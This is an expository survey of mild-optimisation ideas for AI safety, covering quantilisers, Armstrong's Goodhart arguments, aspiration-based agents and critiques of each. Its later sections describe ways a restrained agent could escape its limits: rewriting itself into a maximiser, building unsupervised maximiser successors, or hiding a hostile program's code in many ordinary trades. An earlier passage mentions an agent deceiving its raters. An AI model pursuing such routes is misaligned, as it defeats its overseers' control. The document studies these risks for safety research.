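Gillen also expects uncertainty to be easier to learn than human values, since a rule as simple as "be less sure the further you are from the training data" might be enough. This rule needs a good measure of distance. The classifier that mistook an altered picture of a panda for a gibbon was almost certain of its answer, even though the picture differed from its training data in the way that mattered for classifying it.

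Long plans pose a difficulty too, because an agent that makes each of twenty steps twice as likely as usual can make the whole sequence about a million times as likely. Gillen's q applies to the whole plan, and the agent would draw the steps one at a time, each depending on the steps before it. The commenter doubted that many real planning problems can be split up exactly in this way. Gillen hoped that an approximate split would be enough, perhaps with some plans rejected afterwards to correct the odds, but he had not yet worked on it.

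Another reply was that developers can always get a little more out of the agent by letting it optimise slightly harder, and no single increase looks dangerous. Gillen thought that a q derived from theory would be a bit less tempting to adjust than one set by hand, which is probably right.

In his design, φ stays fixed after deployment. The agent therefore cannot reason its way to unwarranted certainty about human values, but it also cannot act with less restraint as it gains experience. A commenter warned that an agent that instead keeps treating ratings as evidence of a true goal may end up pursuing high ratings, for instance by deceiving the raters.

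Gillen's method can optimise harder than a fixed q allows where the estimates are good. The gain is smaller if the base distribution is poor. Among randomly generated plans, for example, useful ones are so rare that q would have to be tiny and the bound on φ's errors extremely tight. In exchange, designers give up a limit on harm that they can state in advance. A fixed q caps harm relative to the base distribution however badly they understand the goal. Gillen's agent has a bound of the same form, but its q depends on B, so an overly optimistic B loosens the bound without anyone noticing.

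### Maximising over every goal the designers might have meant

In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Armstrong begins his case against separate restraint with a robot on a row of three squares. The robot scores 1 point for each turn it spends on the square its designers wanted. That is either the left square or the right one, and it gives the left square a 50.1% chance. To maximise its expected score, it should go left and stay there forever. This looks like a typical Goodhart failure, because a tiny difference in probability makes the robot ignore the other possible goal completely.

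But walking back and forth between the ends, which looks fairer, is worse for both goals. The robot would spend half its time on the middle square and a quarter on each end, so it would average 0.25 points per turn whichever goal is right. Staying on the left earns an expected 0.501. Before anyone knows which goal will turn out more likely, even a person who wants the robot on the right should prefer that it pick one end and stay there, because a 50% chance of 1 point per turn is better than a certain 0.25.

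In this example, pursuing the likeliest goal is best because the two goals exclude each other and are equally easy to satisfy. Armstrong's general rule is to maximise the average of all the candidate goals, weighted by their probabilities. If we add a square worth 0.7 under the left-hand goal and 0.5 under the right-hand one, the robot will go there, since the square's expected score is 0.6. The rule can also sacrifice one goal for another. The robot will choose a square worth 1.5 under the left-hand goal and −0.1 under the right-hand one, because its expected score is about 0.7, even though that square is worse than useless if the right-hand goal is the true one.

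Armstrong thinks people fear Goodhart's law because they know things about their true goal that they have left out of the agent's beliefs. He describes several ways this omission makes maximising go wrong.

The true goal may get very little weight or be missing from the agent's candidates altogether, because learning methods often favour simple explanations and human values are probably complicated. Armstrong thinks this is probably the most important problem to solve in the area.

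The true goal may also be hard to satisfy. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 99% to the true goal and 1% to a crude alternative, but the true goal can score at most 100 while the alternative can score up to a million. The alternative can contribute up to 10,000 to the average and the true goal at most 99, so the agent works almost entirely on the alternative. Armstrong proposes rescaling the candidates, for example so that each has a best achievable score of 1, but he concedes that every method of rescaling introduces small distortions.

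Diminishing returns matter even when they are mild. In Armstrong's version, a robot that has spent n turns on a square gets 1/(log n + 1) points for the next turn there. After 20 turns this is about 0.25. Even a robot that is 75% sure of the left goal expects only 0.19 from another turn there, against 0.25 from an early turn on the right, so it is soon worth crossing over. Armstrong suggests that human values probably have diminishing returns too, because a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both. An agent that is told this will spread its efforts without needing an outside limit.

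The expectation that a proxy will fail is useful information for the agent. *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), also by Armstrong, describes an agent whose proxy goal is to make pieces of metal, when its designers may want real nails. A strange alternative is that they want twice the number of pieces of metal minus the number of nails. If the agent finds the two equally likely, the nails cancel out and it should make as many pieces of metal as possible. Telling the agent that nobody wants the strange alternative changes what it should do.

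Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) shows how much such information can help. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 things, and the level of each is the square root of the amount spent on it. People certainly care about 5 of them and also value 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100.

- If its goal is the average of the 5 known things, it spends 200 on each, raising them to about 14, and nothing on the rest.
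- If its goal is the average of all 105 things people care about, it raises the known ones to about 8 and each uncertain one to about 0.8.
- If its goal is the lowest level among the 105, it raises all 1,005 to about 1, because any of them might be the one that matters.

In Armstrong's own version, some of the uncertain things are much harder to raise. When there are only a few of these, the agent whose goal depends on the lowest level mostly neglects them, on the chance that people want none of them. With 40, the chance that people want at least one is over 98%, so the agent raises them along with everything else. It is still a maximiser, and its caution comes entirely from its beliefs about what people value. That caution lowers the known things from 14 to 1.

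He applies the same reasoning to worst-case rules like Gillen's in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). Anyone who adopts such a rule should have a reason to think it will work. That reason can go into the agent's beliefs about the goal, where the agent can also weigh it against other possible gains.

### When the true goal is not among the candidates

Abram Demski replied to Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He questions why maximising a weighted average of imperfect goals should be safe if maximising a single imperfect goal is dangerous, since the average is itself an imperfect goal. The average may withstand more optimisation pressure than any of its parts, but Demski sees no reason why it should withstand unlimited pressure.

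Including the true goal among the candidates does not guarantee that the agent will respect it. Suppose the true goal has a weight of 0.4, and the other candidates agree with one another and have a combined weight of 0.6. One plan scores 1 on the true goal and 0.3 on the others, for a weighted average of 0.58. Another scores 0 on the true goal and 1 on the others, for an average of 0.6, so the agent chooses it. Demski concludes that without further assumptions, only a weight above one half ensures that the agent gives the true goal any consideration. He adds that the real situation should be better, because candidates that fit the same evidence about human wishes will tend to overlap.

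Armstrong answered that the argument depends on the true goal having no steep losses. If people would see losing something key as a disaster, the score for failing the true goal might be −10 instead of 0. The second plan's average then drops to −3.4, and the agent avoids it. This works in the example, but the designers have to know about the steep losses and include them.

The deeper disagreement is about candidate goals that nobody thought of. Armstrong starts from a finished list of 1,005 variables and acknowledges that producing it would be a challenge. In his exchange with Demski, he proposed defining the true goal as the output of a specified procedure for working out human preferences, which would put it among the candidates by definition. Demski doubted that people have an exact utility function for such a procedure to find. They agreed that adding information about the goal reduces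 Goodhart problems, but left open whether it could remove them.

Gillen's team took a position between these two views. If an agent's beliefs about its goal are correct, it does best by maximising expected value, and the results will on average be at least as good as it expected. But the best-looking plans are usually far from the cases where designers have data, so the agent must rely on its starting assumptions there. Its beliefs are then a proxy for the correct ones, and maximising selects for mistakes in them. The team suspects in *AISC team report* that adding uncertainty about those beliefs only moves the problem up a level.

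*Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), by the philosopher Sven Neth, shows that in a model where resources are limited and improving any feature of the world uses some of them, fully maximising any proxy pushes every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level. Suppose people value happiness x and beauty y equally, and the feasible worlds are those where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20 and neither x nor y is below zero. Starting from x = y = 3, an agent that maximises happiness alone ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, and total value falls from 6 to 4.25. Starting from x = y = 2, the same endpoint raises total value slightly, from 4 to 4.25, so the harm depends on how much of the neglected feature there was to lose.

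The same thing would happen to Armstrong's agent if none of its candidate goals included beauty. Neth observes that using a set of proxies does not solve the problem if all of them miss a feature that matters. Neth finds "chill optimization" a more plausible remedy. It means stopping maximisation when things start to get worse, building a better proxy and trying again. People need only notice whether things are getting better or worse, which is much easier than measuring everything they value. However, this approach offers little protection against a single disastrous action with no earlier decline.

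Gillen's method requires less than Armstrong's on this point. It needs only a φ that gives some probability to the right value for each plan, which developers can test on typical plans, whereas Armstrong's needs a candidate goal that contains the concept of beauty. Armstrong's agent can choose a plan that no human would ever try, if the expected value is high enough, while Gillen's agent can choose only from the base distribution. But nothing limits the harm Armstrong's agent may do if its candidates are all wrong in the same way. Armstrong's argument is sound as decision theory and is a good reason to tell an agent everything its designers know about the goal, but it helps less when the designers suspect they have forgotten something.

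### Agents that aim for an acceptable range

An agent can also work without a goal to maximise. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the user names some measurable quantities and a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration. For example, an order for ten pieces of fruit at no more than €1 each becomes the condition that oranges plus apples equal 10 and the total cost is at most €10. An eleventh orange would put the result outside the range, so the agent has no reason to buy one.

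The results must fall within the range on average. With a single quantity, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach from each situation. It then picks an action freely. If the expected total would be too high or too low, it randomises between that action and another that errs in the opposite direction. For example, if the target is 5 and the two actions have expected totals of 8 and 2, it takes each with probability one half. After each step it carries forward a new range it can still reach. Dima and colleagues prove that this always meets a feasible aspiration, provided the agent has a correct model of a world with finitely many states that never repeat.

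Many actions will usually keep the agent on course, so it can choose among them for safety. It can prefer actions close to a default policy learned from people, or actions that avoid situations from which it could throw the world into disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising these safety measures too, since that would bring back the original problem. They suggest choosing at random with a preference for safer actions. The rationale, as with quantilisation, is that a randomly chosen adequate action is unlikely to be especially harmful.

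An aspiration can have an upper limit, unlike a satisficer's threshold. If it starts without one, it may gain one as the agent narrows the aspiration's range over time. Users can also set aspirations for events, such as at least a 90% chance that a treatment works and at most a 0.1% chance of a dangerous side effect.

The acceptable range can lie well beyond anything people have achieved, as long as it is feasible, and no base distribution limits which actions the agent may take. But the guarantee covers only the averages of the named quantities. An agent told to buy ten oranges on average could buy none half the time and twenty the other half, so Dima and colleagues suggest also favouring actions that make the total less variable. For harms the user did not name, the design relies on the extra safety measures, which have no equivalent of the 1/q bound.

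## The objection that good futures may look nothing like typical ones

Limiting how hard an AI pursues its goal makes excellent actions rare as well as terrible ones, which is a serious drawback if most good futures would look very unusual to people today. An alignment researcher who posts as leogao put this objection most clearly, in a short online comment on 16 October 2022. He was replying to another commenter, Jacob Cannell, in an argument about whether computer-generated faces show that an AI can learn human values.

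### From faces to futures

Yudkowsky had long argued that human value is fragile. If designers left one thing out of an AI's goal, such as the wish not to be bored, its ideal future might be a single perfect moment repeated over and over. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks wrong at once, yet systems that learn faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Grace thought that an AI that learned her values as well as these systems learn faces might plausibly carry them out better than she does.

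One critic asked what would happen if someone told such a system to produce the most face-like image possible. A defender of Grace's analogy answered that the generator's most typical output is a normal face. leogao thought this was the wrong test. An AI that chooses actions will look for whatever scores highest on its measure of value, so that measure has to stay accurate even when the AI searches hard. A system can produce typical faces without any such measure. For example, he said, the most probable text, after correcting for length, is one word repeated over and over, and someone who wants a really good essay needs a reliable way to judge its quality.

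Cannell answered that the best image generators use diffusion rather than searching for the most face-like image. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it a little at a time until a picture remains. Developers steer this process with a second model that scores how well the image fits a request, while the diffusion model keeps the picture realistic. Cannell suggested that an AI could plan in the same way, with a model of realistic futures steered by a learned measure of what people value. This would be a kind of mild optimisation, with the model of realistic futures as the base distribution. Cannell was not sure that anyone had tried it.

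leogao accepted that the generator keeps the images realistic, and that steering without it produces nightmarish ones. But he argued that the method works because developers trade quality for typicality. The trade costs little when the request is for a face, since faces are common in the training images. He predicted that it would cost much more with a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except those containing faces. Getting good faces out of that model by steering would be very fiddly or impossible, and the results would tend to be weird.

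### A generator that has never seen a face

The mathematics of steering shows why he expected this. At each step, the generator proposes a slightly cleaner image x. The program then shifts the proposal in the direction that most increases log p(face | x), the logarithm of the probability that the scoring model gives to x being a face. A number s sets the size of the shift. Roughly speaking, the final image comes from a distribution proportional to

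p(x) × p(face | x)^s

where p(x) is the image's probability under the generator alone.

Suppose that, without steering, the generator is a billion times as likely to produce a picture without a face as a good picture of a face. The scoring model gives a typical picture without a face a 0.001 probability of containing one, and gives a real face a probability of 1. At s = 1, the output is still a million times as likely to be a picture without a face. The two are equally likely at s = 3, and at s = 4 the face is a thousand times as likely. But steering this strong can also produce any other one-in-a-billion image that the scoring model mistakenly rates as a face, and there may be far more of those than good faces. If the generator gives faces a probability of exactly zero, no value of s will produce one.

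OpenAI had run something close to this experiment ten months before leogao's comment. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes an image generator and a smaller version for public release. The team removed pictures of people from the smaller version's training data to make it harder to misuse. Testers then gave it adversarial prompts but got no recognisable image of a human. When the team steered it with CLIP, a public scoring model whose training data included people, the two models together showed some ability to make face-like objects and produced some recognisable facial expressions.

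This fits the prediction but is only weak evidence for it. The public version was small and had fewer images to learn from, and it also drew orange triangles and recycling symbols poorly, though nobody had removed those from the data. Another public generator that had not gone through this filter did about as well or somewhat better under the same steering, so part of the trouble may have come from the steering method. The experiment does show that a scoring model that recognises faces could not easily make up for a generator that rarely produces them.

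### Strange futures and strange plans

leogao called this kind of restraint "fatally flawed for planning". He gave two reasons in a single sentence and chose not to argue for them further, because he thought he and Cannell first had to settle whether hard optimisation makes a learned measure of value fail.

One reason is that an AI that stays close to familiar states of the world cannot reach very unfamiliar ones. leogao believes that most good futures would seem weird from the present. He offers no evidence, but history gives this belief some support. A farmer in 1500 would have found a country where almost every child survives and almost nobody farms very strange. If the next few centuries could bring improvements as large, an AI that prefers futures like the present would tend to miss them.

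Cannell replied that people don't seem to have much difficulty planning for weird futures, and that a planning model would learn to do new things if developers retrained it on its own plans. The first point matters for quantilisers because their base distribution may come from people. Engineers planned a Moon landing before anyone had been to the Moon, so a good model of human engineers should give some probability to plans for things that have never happened, though it would give less to plans that no engineer has thought of.

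leogao's other reason concerns the plan. Suppose an AI proposes making ordinary fertiliser by a chemical process that nobody has tried. The predicted result is familiar, so a restraint on results alone would allow it. But the AI's model of the world is imperfect, and it has had the least testing on things that nobody has done. If designers cannot rely on its prediction that an unfamiliar process will have a familiar result, they have to keep the process itself close to familiar ones. In practice, leogao concludes, the restraint applies to plans, and the AI can do nothing very different from what people have done before.

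Cannell answered general worries about imperfect world models by arguing that an AI needs nothing close to a perfect model to match human intelligence, and that it is inconsistent to imagine a superintelligence whose model is too poor to evaluate plans. Cannell also saw no reason why imperfect planning should lead to bad results more often than good ones. The point about superintelligence is fair, since a very capable AI could probably judge many new plans better than a committee of experts. But a search for the best-looking plan favours plans that the model overrates, so its errors will not be evenly divided between good surprises and bad ones. Even a perfect model would not loosen a quantiliser's limit on each action, which depends only on q and the base distribution.

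The two reasons are easy to confuse because strange plans often have strange results. The examples below separate them.

| | Result is like the present | Result is unlike the present |
|---|---|---|
| Plan is like past plans | Resurfacing a road | Ending a disease through ordinary drug tests |
| Plan is unlike past plans | Making fertiliser by an untried process | Running a society through untried institutions |

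Impact measures, such as the one in Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), restrict the right-hand column, whereas a quantiliser restricts the bottom row. An AI with an impact measure should not end a disease, even by ordinary methods, unless its designers exempt that effect.

### One chance in a billion

The 1/q bound limits how often a quantiliser can choose an unusual plan, however good the plan is. Suppose a completely harmless plan would do enormous good but has a one-in-a-billion probability under the base distribution. At q = 0.1, the agent chooses it with a probability of at most one in a hundred million, even if it scores highest on the proxy goal. At that rate, an agent facing the same decision a thousand times a day would take about 274 years, on average, to choose it once. If the plan's base probability is zero, the agent never chooses it, whatever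 the value of q.

Designers could lower q, but it would have to be extremely small. To choose the good plan half the time, the agent needs a q of no more than two in a billion. Suppose the scheme that crashes the stock market also has a base probability of one in a billion, and the two plans rank highest. With q at two in a billion, the agent keeps only these two and picks each half the time. In general, to choose a plan of base probability γ with probability p, the agent needs a q of at most γ/p. It may then cause p/γ times the expected hidden cost of its base distribution, so the limit on harm has to be ten times looser if the good plan is ten times rarer.

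One critic of quantilisation described a quantiliser as roughly equivalent to a perfect optimiser that must specify its strategy in fewer than log₂(1/q) bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no choice. At q = 0.1 this limit is about 3.3 bits, while singling out a one-in-a-billion plan takes about 30. The base distribution has to supply the remaining bits by making the plan more likely to begin with.

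The same limit applies to benefits in general. The proof of the 1/q bound requires only that the hidden cost is never negative, so it works equally well for a hidden benefit that is never negative:

expected hidden benefit under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden benefit under γ

The quantiliser's bound also limits visible benefits. If people do an average of 5 units of good per decision and never less than zero, a 0.1-quantiliser cannot average more than 50. For this reason, Carey suggested in an online essay that quantilisation suits tasks where doing better than a human demonstrator by some small factor is enough. It may suit packing boxes or answering routine letters, but it does not suit a task that no human team has come close to completing.

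"One chance in a billion" has to be the probability of a kind of plan, not of its exact wording. Any particular page of text is far less likely than that, yet a quantiliser can still write pages. The bound also applies to groups of actions, so plans that share a crucial idea can together become at most 1/q times as likely as before. The objection therefore depends on how rarely people would have the idea.

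A very accurate model of human behaviour can make the problem worse. In a discussion of quantilisation, one commenter pointed out that a good enough model might predict a person's next action with near certainty. Suppose it gives one action a 99% probability. Even if every alternative scores higher, a 0.1-quantiliser takes that action 90% of the time, because it samples from the top 10% of the probability and the alternatives make up only 1%. The commenter considered having the person randomise deliberately, but doubted that people could do this well, and also suggested basing the probabilities on a measure of each action's impact instead of on human behaviour. That would make a harmless plan more likely even if no human would think of it, but only if the measure correctly rated the plan as harmless.

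leogao's comparison was with training under a KL penalty, which sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an action can become. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to γ(a) × e^(U(a)/β), where U(a) is its proxy score. If every other action scores 0, a one-in-a-billion plan becomes an even bet once its score reaches about 21β. An excellent plan can therefore become likely despite being rare, if its score is high enough. So can a terrible plan that the proxy overrates by the same amount.

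*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classes quantilisers as a form of limited optimisation. According to the paper, the intuition behind limited optimisation is that an AI has to optimise harder to find a way of cheating on its reward than to find the behaviour its designers want. This is plausible for everyday tasks, where people have already found good methods and cheating would require something more unusual. It is much less plausible when the desired behaviour is also unusual, because a limit tight enough to stop the AI from finding the cheat may also stop it from finding the solution.

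### Benefits that nobody was counting

The bound sets a maximum for hidden benefits but no minimum, so a quantiliser may also do less good than the people it imitates. Taylor raised this possibility when discussing butterfly effects, the large and distant consequences that small acts can have. Perhaps most ordinary actions are very good or very bad in the long run. The expected harm of ordinary behaviour would then be high but cancelled by an equally high expected benefit, and a quantiliser might keep most of the harm while losing the benefit.

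Suppose half of all ordinary actions eventually do 1,000 of hidden good and the other half do 1,000 of hidden harm, so people's hidden effects average zero. Counting only the harms, the expected hidden cost of an ordinary action is 500, so the bound allows a 0.1-quantiliser an expected cost of up to 5,000. No action does more than 1,000 of harm, so the bound gives no protection. If 60% of the actions in the top tenth are harmful, the agent's hidden effects average −200, which could easily outweigh what it gains on the proxy goal.

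Whether this happens depends on how the proxy score is related to the hidden effects. Butterfly effects in the strict sense often depend on accidents of timing, such as who happens to meet whom. There is no obvious reason why actions that score higher on profit or speed would have more harmful butterfly effects, so the good and bad effects should still roughly cancel in the top tenth. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice.

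Losses seem more likely to come from unmeasured benefits that follow a pattern. Suppose a clinic scores doctors by the number of patients they see per hour. A doctor who talks longer sometimes notices an illness the patient did not mention, but the fastest tenth of consultations leave little time for this. A quantiliser would copy the hurried consultations and miss those illnesses, although no single consultation would look unusual. Carey's essay therefore requires, as a condition of using a quantiliser, that the AI not make very large unseen benefits less frequent.

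Imitating the whole base distribution avoids this loss, and Carey is somewhat consoled that imitation is theoretically safe when hidden effects can be large in either direction. Imitation might support projects such as emulating human brains in software, or dividing hard questions into small pieces that imitations of human reasoning could answer. But Carey adds that these projects basically make thinking faster rather than better. A thousand software copies of a competent chemist could do decades of work in a few weeks, but they would reason no better than the original chemist.

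Speed could make up for some of this. A thousand fast copies might produce within days an idea that a chemist has once in a career. But someone then has to pick it out from a huge number of worse ideas. Choosing the best-scoring one by machine is best-of-n sampling with a very large n, which brings back the danger of overrated plans. The copies could instead sort the ideas as human scientists do, through argument, experiment and replication, which would preserve the safety of imitation but also human blind spots.

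### Ordinary actions with extraordinary results

A quantiliser limits what the agent does, but ordinary actions can have extraordinary results. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 untested compounds, one of which would cure a disease that people have always had. Its chemists pick the next compound at random, so they have a one in 10,000 chance of picking the cure. A quantiliser ranks the compounds by how promising they look. If the cure is among the ten most promising, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 has a one in ten chance of testing it next. Testing a compound is an ordinary thing for a chemist to do, yet the result could be a world without the disease.

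The results do not escape the bound, however. If P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, the quantiliser's chance of producing that outcome is

Σ Q(a) P(o | a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) P(o | a)

So the outcome, like the action, can become at most 1/q times as likely as it would be if the people behind the base distribution were making the decision. In the laboratory, the right test and the cure both become a thousand times as likely.

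This limit concerns how probable an outcome is, not how strange it looks. An outcome can be unprecedented and still be likely if people behave as usual. At the beginning of July 1969, nobody had walked on the Moon, but an engineer who knew the Apollo programme could reasonably have expected it to happen within the month. A quantiliser in that engineer's position could easily have helped to bring the landing about.

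The argument about strange futures is therefore wrong about quantilisers in general. It is stronger against impact measures, which restrict how far the world may change. It may also apply to Cannell's planner, depending on what its model of realistic futures has learned. If the model rates futures as more realistic when they resemble the present, the planner will steer away from strange good futures even when ordinary actions lead to them. A model that predicts well how the world changes could rate such a future as quite realistic.

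An AI that cannot find the best future also need not prevent people from reaching it. Grace suggests, as one example of a small but disastrous error in an AI's values, that an AI might take human inaction as a sign that people want things kept as they are, and so crush every attempt at improvement. A quantiliser has no such goal unless its designers supply one. It imitates the better-scoring part of ordinary behaviour and leaves people free to try something bolder. This is less reassuring if AIs come to make most of the important decisions, because few people would then be able to try something bolder.

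A narrower version of the argument about strange plans still holds. A quantiliser cannot bring about a good future if every route to it depends on an idea that the people behind the base distribution would almost never have. The untried fertiliser process may be an example. Asking the AI only to describe the process to human chemists would not avoid the limit, because almost nobody would write that description either. The agent would have to arrive at the idea through a series of fairly ordinary steps, or the designers would have to change the base distribution or lower q and accept the added risk. leogao's belief that most good futures look weird from here does not show how many of them depend on such an idea, because a weird future can begin with ordinary decisions.

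## The objection that a restrained agent can still be dangerous

Designers might accept losing some extraordinary plans if the agent were safe in return, but critics doubt that it would be. A restrained agent could hand its work to an unrestrained one, or do great harm through many choices that each look ordinary.

### Handing the job to a maximiser

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer that scores 1 for each paperclip and accepts any option with an expected score of at least 9, such as a 90% chance of ten paperclips. Suppose it can rewrite its own program. A maximiser in its place would expect at least as many paperclips, because a maximiser always takes the best option and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So whenever the satisficer could reach its threshold by some complicated plan, it could also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser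 and letting the maximiser do the planning. If the rewriting is easy and the plan is hard, becoming a maximiser may be the first satisfactory option it finds.

One reader objected, correctly, that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. But an agent below its threshold has to act, and a commenter called BruceyB described a case in which it can reach the threshold only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. Sally knows she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally can reach her threshold only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

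The example depends on Sally deciding one step at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy, she would choose "refuse the first prize" and leave her program alone, though she would then play this game exactly as a maximiser does. The example also depends on her valuing the tenth paperclip. If she counted any number above nine as nine, she would expect 8.5 either way and gain nothing by rewriting herself. Some commenters preferred to define a satisficer this way, but Armstrong replied that such an agent is a maximiser with a capped score. It may keep counting its paperclips obsessively to make sure it has them.

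A satisficer can also leave itself unchanged and build a separate maximiser to gather resources. One commenter thought this was the real problem, because the maximiser may keep running unsupervised after the satisficer has stopped.

The argument shows that becoming or building a maximiser is often a satisfactory option for a satisficer. Armstrong draws the stronger conclusion that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers find a very good way to rule out that option. A satisficer might find a harmless option first, but nothing in its definition ensures this.

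A quantiliser will rarely delegate like this if the people whose behaviour forms its base distribution rarely do. If they hand the job to a maximiser once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantiliser does so at most once in 100,000.

This protection is weaker where building software agents is ordinary work. As Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency*, a quantiliser has no special reason to build successors that quantilise. It ranks possible successors by the proxy goal, and an unrestrained successor will often score higher than a restrained one. If engineers asked for an automated assistant would build a dangerous maximiser 2% of the time, and those designs rank highest, a 0.1-quantiliser will build one 20% of the time.

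The 1/q bound still holds in this example, because the hidden cost of building a successor includes everything the successor goes on to do. But a 2% chance of disaster was already far too high, so the base distribution was never safe. Designers could remove all agent-building from it, which would rule out little useful work in a warehouse but a great deal in a software company. Formal results on how an agent can trust a successor whose actions it can't predict don't yet help, since according to Demski and Garrabrant they cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers.

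### Many small choices

If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of handing its job to a maximiser, it could do so about once every ten days. The risk can also grow faster than this simple addition suggests, because some harms come from a combination of choices. The 1/q bound covers a single decision, and when an agent quantilises many decisions separately, the factors of 1/q can multiply.

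Taylor showed this in 2015 with two simple games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. The base distribution makes all numbers equally likely, and q is 12.5%.

If the agent quantilises each game separately, it picks both numbers at random from the range 0.875 to 1. Under the base distribution, both numbers fall in that range only 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64 of the time, so the agent makes every such pair 64 times as likely. If it treats the two games as one decision, it picks at random from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5, and makes each of them only 8 times as likely. Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. Choosing separately then causes 64 times the base distribution's expected harm, and choosing jointly causes 8 times.

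The joint method scores lower on average, about 1.67 against 1.875, and the gap widens quickly as the number of decisions grows. The table extends Taylor's game to 1,000 numbers.

| How the agent chooses 1,000 numbers | Average total score | Largest possible increase in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 500 | None |
| Separately, q = 0.9977 each time | 501 | 10 times |
| Jointly, q = 0.1 for the whole list | 516 | 10 times |
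| Separately, q = 0.1 each time | 950 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times |

The joint agent keeps the tenfold bound but does only about 3% better than imitation. The agent in the last row does nearly as well as a maximiser, which would score 1,000, but its bound provides no useful guarantee.

Quantilising each decision separately is much less worrying if the harms from different decisions just add together. Suppose the total harm from two actions is c(a₁) + c(a₂), as when each careless delivery breaks one parcel. The expected value of each term is at most 1/q times its expected value under the base distribution, so the same bound holds for the total, however many decisions there are.

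Taylor warned that limiting each action separately can fail to limit the harm the actions do together. In Taylor's example, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. A second computer records 0 when the AI buys and 1 when it sells, and after a million minutes, or nearly two years, it runs the resulting file as a program. If the AI has chosen its trades to spell out the code of a hostile AI, the second computer will start that AI. Each trade was ordinary, and none was more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. A trader that tossed a coin would produce that exact file with a probability of one in 2 to the power of a million, but a designer who added up the harm trade by trade would conclude that the AI was at most twice as dangerous as the coin-tossing trader.

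Taylor did not claim that a trader quantilising each trade separately would spell out the hidden message. It has no reason to if it ranks each trade by that trade's expected profit, and Taylor's intuition was that separate quantilisation is usually safe. The example proves only that the assumption of additive harm can fail badly. Taylor left open whether a weaker assumption would allow separate choices while ruling out the hidden message.

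Quantilising each action separately does little to restrain an agent that plans far ahead, unless its q is close to 1 or its base distribution strongly favours one option at each step. A trader with q = 0.5 and two equally likely options each minute always takes the one it ranks higher. If it ranks them by their effect on its final score, and expects to choose in the same way later, it maximises over the whole sequence of a million trades. It would then send the message if starting the hostile AI raised its score.

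When an agent quantilises each choice separately, its combined behaviour can exceed the bound on any single choice. Quantilising a whole plan at once avoids this, but the designers have to decide where the plan ends. An agent that quantilises its work one day at a time still makes 365 separate choices a year. A company that runs a thousand copies of the agent has the same problem, because their combined behaviour may exceed the bound even if each copy stays within it.

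### Counting bits

The trader's message consists of a million yes-or-no choices, or a million bits. An online writer called itaibn0 likened a quantiliser to a perfect optimiser with only log₂(1/q) bits to describe its strategy, which is about 20 bits when q is one in a million. Itaibn0 concluded that quantilisation adds little to an older safety idea, limiting how much an AI can output. MIRI researchers had considered that idea and were generally not satisfied with it, so itaibn0 judged quantilisers a failure as well.

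One half of the argument is that the quantiliser does at least as well as the optimiser. There are about a million different strings of 20 bits. If the base distribution gives each of the strategies they describe a probability of about one in a million, the best of them fills the top millionth of the distribution by itself, unless something even better is there. A quantiliser with q set to one in a million will therefore choose something at least as good.

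The optimiser does at least as well as the quantiliser. A computer program can produce a long numbered list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution. About one in a million belongs to the top millionth, so the first few million entries will almost certainly include one. The optimiser can output that entry's number, which takes about 22 bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the list-making program and the instruction to carry out the chosen entry.

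The first half of the argument fails for the base distributions that Taylor had in mind. It requires every strategy with a short description to have a reasonable share of the probability, which isn't true of human behaviour. Suppose one of a million plans would crash the stock market, and that plan scores highest. Twenty bits are enough to select it, so an optimiser does so every time. A quantiliser with q at one in a million applies the same twenty bits, but if a human trader would choose the plan once in a billion decisions, the quantiliser chooses it at most once in a thousand.

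The second half works for any base distribution, but the extra bits matter because each one corresponds to halving q, which doubles the harm that the bound allows. Theorists who compare program lengths usually ignore a fixed number of extra bits. In this case, thirty extra bits, which is less than four letters of ordinary computer text, would loosen the bound by a factor of about a billion.

Designers could save those bits by giving the optimiser a list of a few million samples from the base distribution, which it can't influence, and having it pick the best one. This is best-of-n sampling, which satisfies a bound of the same kind as the quantiliser's. The two designs can therefore be made nearly equivalent, but only if the output limit restricts the optimiser to samples from the base distribution. This undermines itaibn0's conclusion, because an ordinary output limit doesn't provide such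 a bound.

Bits still help show why repeated decisions are dangerous. A 0.1-quantiliser gets about 3.3 bits per choice, so a thousand separate choices give it about 3,300 bits, enough to write a short computer program.

### A base distribution worth trusting, and a setting to turn

Each of these replies depends on the dangerous action being very rare in the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant ask where such a "trusted" distribution would come from, and Carey requires the human demonstrations it is based on to be good enough.

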